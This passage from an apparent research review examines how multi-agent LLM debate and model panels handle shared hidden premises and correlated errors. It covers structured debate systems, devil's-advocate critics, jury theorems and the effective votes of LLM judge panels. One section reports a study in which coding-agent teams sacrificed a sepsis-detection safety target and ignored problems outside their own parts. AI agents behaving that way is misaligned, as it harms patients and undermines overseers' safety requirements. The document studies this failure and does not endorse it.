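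The extra visibility didn't lead to more correct answers. Compared with ordinary debate, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with Qwen on both datasets and 6 points lower with Llama, although these differences could be due to chance.

The protocol also gives agents no place to state a warrant. In the bridge example, an agent could write "it will carry the lorry tomorrow" as its claim and "lorries crossed it all last year" as its ground. The other two agents could mark the claim "agree" and cite the same lorries. All three would have followed the instructions without stating the assumption that the bridge has not weakened since.

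### Giving assumptions a place of their own

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, go further with a system called CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language). They designed it for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Before the debate, each agent fills in a structured record of its position, which includes:

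- definitions of its key terms
- assumptions that it accepts without outside support
- evidence, with a source for each item
- claims, with the assumptions, evidence or other claims that each depends on, and the steps that lead from them to the claim
- the strongest objections it knows of, and questions it can't yet answer

The agent gives each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim a strength between 0 and 1, which is roughly its probability of being true. No claim can be stronger than its weakest support:

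strength of a claim ≤ lowest strength among the items it depends on

Suppose an agent gives last year's lorry records a strength of 0.95 and the assumption that the bridge has not weakened a strength of 0.6. Its claim that the bridge will hold can have a strength of at most 0.6, because a claim can be no stronger than its weakest listed premise. If the agent forgets to list the assumption, the limit rises to 0.95. The limit can also be too high when every premise is listed. If a claim needs three independent premises that are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. The rule still allows the claim a strength of 0.8.

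An unlisted premise can do more damage in the agent's overall score, which for n claims is:

overall strength = average strength of the claims × n / (n + 1)

This formula rewards positions that rest on several claims. One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives an overall strength of 0.45, and three such claims give 0.675. That increase makes sense if the claims have separate support, but the agent gets it even if all three rely on the same unlisted premise.

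During the debate, other agents have a chance to find what is missing. In each round, every agent challenges specific items in the others' records, and the challenged agent replies. A separate judge model scores both sides and upholds the challenge if the challenger's score is higher by a set margin. The challenged agent must then lower the strength of something in its record and add the objection to the record.

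### The argument from neural noise

One exchange shows how this can expose a missing premise. An agent arguing as a "supernaturalist" defended free will against research on the readiness potential, brain activity that builds up before a person is aware of intending to move. It cited a study that interprets this activity as random neural noise rather than the start of a decision, and used that to support free will.

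The debater arguing as an "empiricist" asked the supernaturalist why reclassifying the signal as noise would support the existence of undetermined choices. This question is close to Toulmin's "How do you get there?" The supernaturalist replied that if the signal is only noise, it doesn't settle the choice in advance, so a person can still intervene consciously.

The judge upheld the challenge by 0.8 to 0.3 and wrote out the premise the argument needed: if the brain signal doesn't determine a choice in advance, the choice is genuinely undetermined. The supernaturalist had neither stated nor defended this premise. It could easily be false, because some other deterministic process might produce the choice.

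The premise came up because the two agents disagreed. An empiricist has good reason to ask how a supernaturalist argues from noise to free will. If both agents had been defending free will, neither would have gained much by asking.

### How far CHAL's results go

Agents in CHAL debates often attacked premises, which Giovannelli and Kent call undermining. Over five rounds, each agent made an average of about 14 to 16 of these attacks, eight or nine attacks on inferences, and only about one direct rebuttal of a conclusion.

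These counts don't measure how often agents found hidden premises. Undermining includes attacks on stated evidence, definitions and strength ratings, while the neural-noise challenge counts as an attack on an inference. The prompt also listed strategies for the agents to choose from, grouped by type of attack. Without a comparison with ordinary debate, we can't tell how much the structured records contributed.

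The experiments are also limited because the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played every debater and the judge, and the debaters' worldviews came from their instructions. The questions have no agreed answers, so there was no way to check whether the debates led to better answers.

The results depended heavily on the judge's standards. When the judge scored only logic, it upheld 59% of the challenges, and the empiricist won eight of ten debates. When it scored only ethics, it upheld 14% and left 73% unresolved, and the supernaturalist won nine of ten. A missing premise therefore counts against an argument only if the judge looks for that kind of fault.

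A record that Giovannelli and Kent print in full seems to contain a false premise that nobody caught. One agent cited field experiments by "Doe & Roe (2024)" and used them to mark an open question as resolved. Doe and Roe are conventional placeholder names, so the study looks invented. Several of the record's 21 objections are about what the agent's evidence shows, but none is about whether the studies exist, though the record might omit objections that the judge rejected. Checking whether the Doe and Roe study exists would take a library search, and further argument between the agents would be unlikely to help.

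### Questions that don't depend on doubt

The empiricist produced its own question, but a program can also supply one. Walton's critical questions work well for this because each type of argument has its own set, so nobody has to doubt the premise first. In the second bridge debate, a program could prompt all three models to check whether the bridge is in the same condition as last year, even though they agree.

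In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had models check their reasoning against critical questions based on Toulmin's account of argument before giving a final answer. The models did better on reasoning and mathematics tasks than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The study tested models working alone, and it measured the quality of their answers rather than the premises that came up.

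In a debate, asking a critical question would probably do more to reveal a premise than to correct it. In the first bridge debate, the vote was still unanimous after C raised the bridge's condition. The program also has to identify the type of argument correctly.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

People have long appointed devil's advocates, who argue against a group's view whatever they privately believe. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, provide the most relevant human experiment because they assessed the quality of the assumptions that groups brought out as well as their recommendations. They compared three ways of working on a business problem:

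- **Consensus:** members discuss the problem freely until they agree.
- **Devil's advocacy:** half the group makes a recommendation and lists its assumptions, and the other half criticises both.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** half the group makes a recommendation and lists its assumptions. The other half takes opposing assumptions and builds a rival recommendation on them.

Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, two kinds of structured conflict, both produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

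Dialectical inquiry may have done better because it tells people what to do with an assumption. A devil's advocate in the bridge debate could spend the whole time questioning last year's traffic figures. In a dialectical group, if one half lists "the bridge has not weakened" as an assumption, the other half has to suppose that it has weakened and work out what would follow. This works even if nobody doubts the premise, as long as someone lists it.

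Appointed critics seem less effective than people who really disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied three-person groups of employees and managers choosing what further information to read. Groups tend to pick information that supports the option they already prefer. Including a member who favoured another option reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than a devil's advocate did.

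Real dissent works better than an appointed critic, but a group whose members all share a premise has no real dissenter on that point. Such a group can still appoint a critic.

### Appointed critics among language models

Language models can be unconvincing devil's advocates. In Arman's experiment, Gemini agents that had to find a flaw in their consensus usually kept its false claim and explained it differently. In Ku's experiment, agents with assigned stances did worse than a single model.

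*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a permanent critic. This agent, called the Skeptic, is instructed to challenge a draft answer's core assumptions as well as its facts and logic. A second agent has to defend the draft, which is meant to bring out the draft's unstated assumptions. A third checks the disputed facts. A judge then accepts the draft, sends it back for revision or asks for a new plan.

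Repeating this cycle seemed to help. Accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions require intermediate steps they don't mention, was 76.7% with one cycle and 82.0% with up to three. GPT-4o rated MAVEN's explanations above those of rival systems on most measures, and five PhD students also preferred them.

But better explanations didn't always mean more correct answers. The most relevant test is TruthfulQA, which is full of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. MAVEN scored 90.0% on it, while the best rival, which has no appointed sceptic, scored 93.7%. One likely reason is that the fact-checking agent relies only on the model's existing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2 played every role in the main experiments, so the Skeptic may not question a misconception the model has learned, and the fact-checker may confirm it.

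### Making one agent responsible

Critics may also fail because no one in particular is responsible for checking the whole answer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which looked at teams that divide up a task rather than debate it. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both.

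Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by one agent. The gap was around 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close this gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat.

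In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. Appointing the lead without the document also helped, but less consistently.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and more likely to ignore a problem outside their own part or leave it to someone else. The agents knew the safety goal from the start, so the study didn't test hidden premises.

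Debaters might neglect their shared premises in the same way, with each model defending its own answer and none examining what the answers have in common. The sepsis results suggest appointing one agent to list and check those premises, with the power to hold back the final answer until it has done so. That would be more specific than asking every debater to be critical, but it is only an analogy, and someone would need to test it in a debate.

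### Learning from earlier mistakes

The appointed agent would still need a way to tell which premises are false. Jin and colleagues look for this information in past debates. In their system, R²-MAD, each agent has a memory of earlier debates on other questions, including every agent's answer and the correct one. From the second round of a new debate, each agent retrieves and reads several similar cases before it responds.

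The choice of cases depends on how far the agents agree. The program picks them one at a time, each time taking the case with the highest score:

score = λ × similarity × outcome − (1 − λ) × overlap

Similarity is how closely the old debate resembles the current one, and overlap is how closely it resembles the cases already chosen. The outcome is 1 if the agent ended that debate with the right answer and 0 otherwise. The weight λ equals 1 − γ × consensus, where consensus is the share of agents giving the most popular answer and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. When the agents are divided, λ is high and the program favours similar debates that ended well. As the agents agree more, λ falls and the program gives more weight to variety.

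Jin and colleagues argue that the most useful memories for a group in agreement are cases where a similar majority turned out to be wrong. But their formula for choosing memories doesn't favor these cases. A case that the agent got wrong scores zero on the first term, so it can be chosen only because it differs from the cases already chosen.

The program also uses the retrieved cases to estimate how reliable each peer is, and labels some responses as high or low confidence. In the theory, giving less weight to agents that share a misconception slows but doesn't reverse the group's drift towards it.

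Across four tests, R²-MAD's average accuracy was 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points higher than that of ordinary debate for the three main models. The gains were larger on questions where most agents in an ordinary debate had started with a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on such questions rose from 17.6% to 29.4% in economics and from 17.4% to 27.1% in engineering.

Some of these larger gains may be due to chance. Jin and colleagues chose questions on which ordinary debate had started badly, so if R²-MAD drew fresh first answers, some would have been better by chance. Also, when the majority was wrong, one of the three agents could still have had the right answer, and the results don't separate those cases from the ones where all three were wrong.

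A memory of past debates can in principle lead debaters to question a premise that none of them doubts, because the correct answers to past questions come from outside the debate. If models had once wrongly judged a bridge safe based on last year's traffic, the record of that error could prompt them to ask about the condition of the bridge they are now debating. They would have to work out why they had been wrong, since the memory records which answers were wrong rather than which premises were false. The method also needs a reliable way to judge whether past answers were right. Jin and colleagues warn that a memory built from systematically mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

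### Changing the question or the models

Some shared premises come from the wording of the question. Kim and Torr point out that a leading question can bias a model before any debate begins. Their method, MoLaCE, has one model combine several ways of interpreting the prompt, so that slanted wording has less influence. It reduced confirmation bias and did at least as well as debate between copies of the same model, with much less computation. This could help with questions such as "How much longer will the bridge keep its full strength?", which assumes that the bridge is at full strength now. It would help less with a false belief that the model holds regardless of the wording.

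When all the debaters share a belief, the obvious remedy is to include a model that doesn't hold it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, found that mixing different models consistently improved existing debate methods. They measured accuracy, so the gains may not have come from models questioning a premise.

Giving one model several roles can lead it to use different parts of what it knows, but can't supply a fact that it lacks. When Giovannelli and Kent had o4-mini argue about free will from 12 worldviews, its opening positions were mostly quite distinct. A model with different training might know a fact that the first one lacks, for example that a certain type of bridge can lose strength quickly without visible damage. Mixing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that one of them will know the missing fact, because they also share many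 of their mistakes.

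## How strongly does agreement between models show that an answer is correct?

When several models give the same answer, a user may reasonably trust it more than an answer from one model. How much more depends on how likely the models are to make the same mistake, which they might do, for example, if they share a false premise.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. In 1785 he considered voters choosing between two options, each voter having the same better-than-even chance of being right. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he argued that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part in it. In the modern version, given in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), the probability that the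 majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided the votes are independent. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

Voters are independent when one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The clearest example of why this matters is what *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* calls the miracle of aggregation, in which a few informed voters can be enough for a large group to reach the right answer. Suppose 10 voters out of 100 know the answer and the other 90 guess. The guesses split roughly 45 to 45, so the informed voters decide the result. If the 90 share a false premise instead, they all vote for the wrong answer and win by 90 to 10.

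Later theorems relax the condition. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a version that Ladha proved in 1992 for jurors whose votes depend on one another. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) builds on a version that allows any number of options, voters of differing ability, and an opinion leader whose influence makes their votes correlated. A shared premise can similarly make models' answers correlated, even if the models never see one another's.

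In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann prove that when voters share the same evidence and circumstances, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. If the shared evidence is misleading, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. As a group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the shared evidence and circumstances point to the right answer, which can be well below 1.

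### When more agreement means less confidence

Suppose several models must choose the stronger of two bridges, and all rely on the premise that the published drawings are up to date. The premise is true with probability 0.9. If it is true, each model picks the stronger bridge with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If it is false, every model picks the weaker bridge because the drawings make it look stronger.

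A single model is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If n models agree, the probability that they are right is:

confidence = (0.9 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1)

The denominator adds the probabilities of the three ways the models can agree: the premise is true and they are all right, the premise is true and they are all wrong, or the premise is false. With three models, the confidence is 0.656 / 0.757, or about 0.87. With ten, it is 0.314 / 0.414, or about 0.76, which is lower than the confidence for one model alone.

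The confidence falls because all ten models are more likely to agree when the premise is false. They always agree in that case, but when the premise is true and each model is right 90% of the time, they all agree in only 35% of cases, since at least one is usually wrong. Seeing all ten agree therefore raises the probability that the premise is false from 10% to 24%. If nine models had picked one bridge and the tenth had picked the other, the premise would have to be true, and the nine would almost certainly be right.

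Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. They show that unanimous evidence can lower confidence once we allow for a systemic failure, a fault that affects all the observations. In the bridge example, the outdated drawings are the systemic failure.

The fall depends on the assumption that the models sometimes misread accurate drawings but never misread outdated ones, which may not hold. If they instead misread both kinds 10% of the time, a model with outdated drawings would occasionally pick the right bridge by accident. The table compares these two cases with a third in which the drawings are certain to be up to date.

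| Models in agreement | False premise always misleads | False premise misleads 90% of the time | Premise certain to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |

In the middle case, confidence levels off at 0.9, the probability that the premise is true. Confidence falls only if the models agree more reliably when the premise is false than when it is true. This could happen if the false premise leads to an easy, tempting answer and the right answer takes several steps that a model can get wrong.

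Despite the fall, adding models does not make the group less accurate. Even when the false premise always misleads, a majority vote is right 87% of the time with three models and 90% with eleven. The extra models outvote individual errors, but they can't raise accuracy above 90%, however many are added, because they all rely on the same drawings.

### A formula for unanimous mistakes

Users rarely know the probability that a shared premise is false. Researchers can, however, give several models questions with known answers and count how often all of them give the same wrong one. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for this rate of wrong unanimity among M models that answer separately:

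wrong unanimity = s^M × Π [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

The symbol Π means that the fractions for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1 are multiplied together. Their product is the probability that all the models err, where a is the models' average accuracy and ρ is their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same questions. The term s is the probability that a model that errs gives the particular wrong answer that the models tend to share. If all the models err, s^M is the probability that they all give that answer.

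Take four models with an accuracy of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.5. Then k = 1, and the product is:

(0.2 / 1) × (1.2 / 2) × (2.2 / 3) × (3.2 / 4) = 0.070

All four models therefore err on 7.0% of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If each model that errs gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, all four agree on that answer for 0.9⁴ × 7.0%, or 4.6%, of questions.

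On the same assumptions, all four models are right on 64% of questions. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 93% of the time, compared with 80% for an answer from one model. If the models' errors were independent, it would be right 99.7% of the time. Agreement is still good evidence in this example, but a unanimous answer is about 25 times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent errors.

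The formula gives a more optimistic result than the example with the drawings because it makes some questions harder than others but includes none that every model is bound to get wrong. Under the formula, adding models keeps reducing the rate of unanimous wrong answers, from 4.6% with four models to 1.8% with eight. Adding models gives no such protection if they all rely on the same outdated drawings.

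### What happened with four real models

Liu tested the idea with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different company. In the main test, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. Self-consistency, a common selection method, takes the most frequent answer. Liu instead had all four models solve the question separately and chose the candidate that most of them supported. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right and the panel's rate of wrong unanimity.

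| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Four-model panel | Wrong unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 0% |
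| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The panel did better on every test, but the largest gain, 20 percentage points, amounts to six questions, and the 2.6-point gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Part of the advantage may come from having stronger models on the panel. When Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from one model at the same average accuracy, mixing models still added 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

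Liu describes shared errors as close to zero in mathematics and more common in science, but the rate was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The rates also understate how often a unanimous answer is wrong, because they include questions on which the panel disagreed. On GPQA, the four models seem to have agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions and been wrong on six of them, so a unanimous answer was right only 77% of the time. The figure was 70% on MMLU-Pro and 99.5% on MATH-500.

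Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA one by one. Two were grading artefacts, in which the models had given the right answer in a different format. Liu traces the other four to conventions or habits that the models share:

- In a chemistry problem, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ/mol, where the answer key has 11.44 kJ/g.
- In another chemistry problem, they identified the right product but left out details of its three-dimensional structure.
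- In an astronomy problem, they linked an absorption line to its best-known source, the 21 cm line of hydrogen, where the key has the cold atomic gas between the stars.
- In a problem about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, they calculated 2,500 revolutions where the key has 3,536.

The synchrocyclotron problem is the clearest case of a hidden premise. Liu says all four models set up the calculation the same way, and the two results differ by a factor of √2, which suggests that a single modelling choice explains the difference. The enthalpy case is more doubtful because Liu describes the two figures as the same quantity in different units, so the models were arguably right unless the question asked for an answer per gram.

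The GPQA results need some caution because the panel scored 35.9%, which is surprisingly low for such capable models. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Liu says the grading compared option letters, but the six cases involve written answers, so the program may have marked other correct answers as wrong too.

### Shared mistakes across companies

Using models from different companies only partly reduces the correlation between their errors. In Liu's study, this correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

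Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from a dozen providers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it is too high, because a lone wrong answer always matches itself. Models with similar accuracy gave the most similar answers. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

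A majority vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which seems too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points above their average, and a user may not know in advance which model is best. The researchers also argue that the models collectively know the answers, since at least one was right on 98.4% of questions. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

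Only five questions were answered wrongly by all 15 models, and some of those failures came from flaws in the questions. One question referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and another was ambiguous. In two others, the right option was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a specific answer instead. Those choices may have rested on the assumption that one of the specific options had to be correct.

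When a question has few options, models can also pick the same wrong answer by chance. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for this when comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71%. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would have produced about 38%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the match rate was 67%, compared with 31% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on six of the twelve questions they both got wrong, which could be luck. These samples are very small, and Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for some questions.

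A model's agreement with itself can be just as misleading. In Ding's main data, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of GPQA questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Some of this consistency was unrelated to the content of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the drop is uncertain because there were only 48 questions.

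### Accuracy and correlation both matter

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more varied pair of models may not make many fewer shared mistakes. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept it is:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

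If each model accepts 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 16.6% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%, while reducing each model's error rate to 25% instead lowers it to 13.0%. A second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's is therefore a poor choice if it makes many more errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern among 15 open-weight models. They used two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. With the first method, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

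They also propose a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. A program presents two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. Someone could test the bridge premise by asking separately whether the bridge has weakened since last year and whether it is at least as strong as it was. But if both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second, the test finds no mistake, even if the bridge has rusted through. Models that sincerely share a false premise would probably give consistent answers like these.

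### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes expresses correlation in a more intuitive form. It is the number of independent voters that would carry the same weight as a given group of correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks more slowly as votes are added if the votes are correlated. Ten models count as ten independent votes when ρ is 0, as 1.8 when ρ is 0.5, and as one when ρ is 1. Adding more models can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

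Researchers have applied this measure to panels of judges, models that assess other models' answers or labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used tasks about inference between sentences, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used labels for online products.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
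|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | about 0.4 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the nine-judge panel, the first five judges supplied 90% of the effective votes. Panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so the questions alone don't explain the strong correlation among the model judges.

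The most capable judges in Hossain's study had the most strongly correlated errors. GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Combining models of different ability may therefore give more independent judgments than combining models from different companies.

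A higher number of effective votes doesn't always produce better decisions. The mixed panel of 11 judges had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time because each model was so accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel's majority was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

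The measure is most useful for judging how much agreement should raise confidence in an answer. Three identical copies of a model that is right 99% of the time count as one vote, so their answer deserves 99% confidence. Raising that figure because all three agree would be double counting. Hossain and colleagues found that such double counting can change a study's conclusions. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference, but a test that counted each example once did not.

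The number of effective votes is also an average over many questions. A group of models may be fairly independent in general but share a premise that decides the answer to one question. On that question, their agreement is worth little more than a single vote.

### After the models have talked

Models that debate can adopt one another's mistakes as well as make the same ones separately. Batra and colleagues measured this effect by comparing their three-copy debates with the control in which each copy reconsidered its answer alone.

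Debate improved accuracy only slightly over a majority vote on the first answers. After three rounds, the gain was 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which could be due to chance. These figures cover only questions where the program could read every answer. Without that restriction, the gain was about three points, partly because unreadable first answers counted against the vote.

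Wrong unanimity, where all copies of a model give the same wrong answer, rose much more clearly. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate raised it by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. After debate, the Qwen group failed to reach the right answer on 10.8% of questions. In about nine in ten of those failures, or 9.8% of all questions, all three copies gave the same wrong answer.

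This is compatible with a small gain in accuracy because debate makes agents agree, whether they are right or wrong. When the agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Following the majority is often sensible, but it also entrenches mistakes. When the initial majority was wrong, all three copies ended up agreeing on its answer in 76% of debates with Qwen and Llama. When the copies reconsidered alone, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

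Batra and colleagues then ran debates for twelve rounds. On questions where the three copies initially disagreed, their final answers were together worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each copy reconsidered alone. The debate figures correspond to an error correlation of 0.90 or more, so the copies were nearly always right together or wrong together.

By that stage, debaters agreed on 94% to 99% of the questions that had initially divided them, while agents working alone agreed on about 36%. Agreement is only informative if it is more common for right answers than for wrong ones. When almost every debate ends in agreement, knowing that a result was unanimous adds little to knowing the group's average accuracy. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that debate need not change average belief in the right answer, even as individual agents change their minds.

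### Ten debaters and a noise control

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found a less favourable result for debate with larger groups. They had ten copies of a small model answer difficult questions and then revise their answers twice. Before revising, each copy saw the reasoning of the other nine in the debate condition, but only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition. In both conditions, the most common final answer became the group's answer. In the table, agreement is the average share of copies that gave the most common answer. The mixed subjects are physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

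| Model and test | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
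| Ministral-3-8B, mixed subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate was less accurate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. With Qwen and Llama, debate also produced more agreement, so the groups that agreed more were slightly less accurate. With Ministral on mathematics, agreement fell along with accuracy. Reading other copies' reasoning seems to have confused the model, and a copy with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time.

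Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a noise control, in which each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. On mathematics, Qwen scored 63.2% in this condition, higher than in debate. The researchers acknowledge that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful examples of arithmetic. But if irrelevant text helps at least as much as the other debaters' arguments, we can't take agreement after a debate as a sign that the arguments were sound.

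The groups often failed to choose a right answer that one of their members had given. When copies of Llama answered questions on the mixed subjects, at least one copy had the right answer in 69.3% of cases, but the group chose it in only 45.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of this gap to conformity. Luck must account for some of it, because when ten copies choose among four options, at least one can easily pick the right answer even if none has a good reason to.

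Different baselines may explain the contrast with Batra's small gains. Batra and colleagues compared debate with a vote on first answers, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna compared it with a vote on answers that each copy had already revised. Their debaters also saw shortened versions of one another's reasoning, listed from most to least confident. The shortening may have made the arguments harder to assess, and the ordering may have made the most confident copy more influential. Both studies used small models, and stronger ones might remain more independent during debate.

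A program can preserve some of the evidence that debate removes by saving the models' answers from before they communicated. In the second bridge debate, all three models finally answered yes, but only A and B had done so at first. C changed its answer in response to A and B, so its final yes adds little independent support. A's and B's first answers aren't fully independent of each other either, because both assume that the bridge has not weakened since last year.
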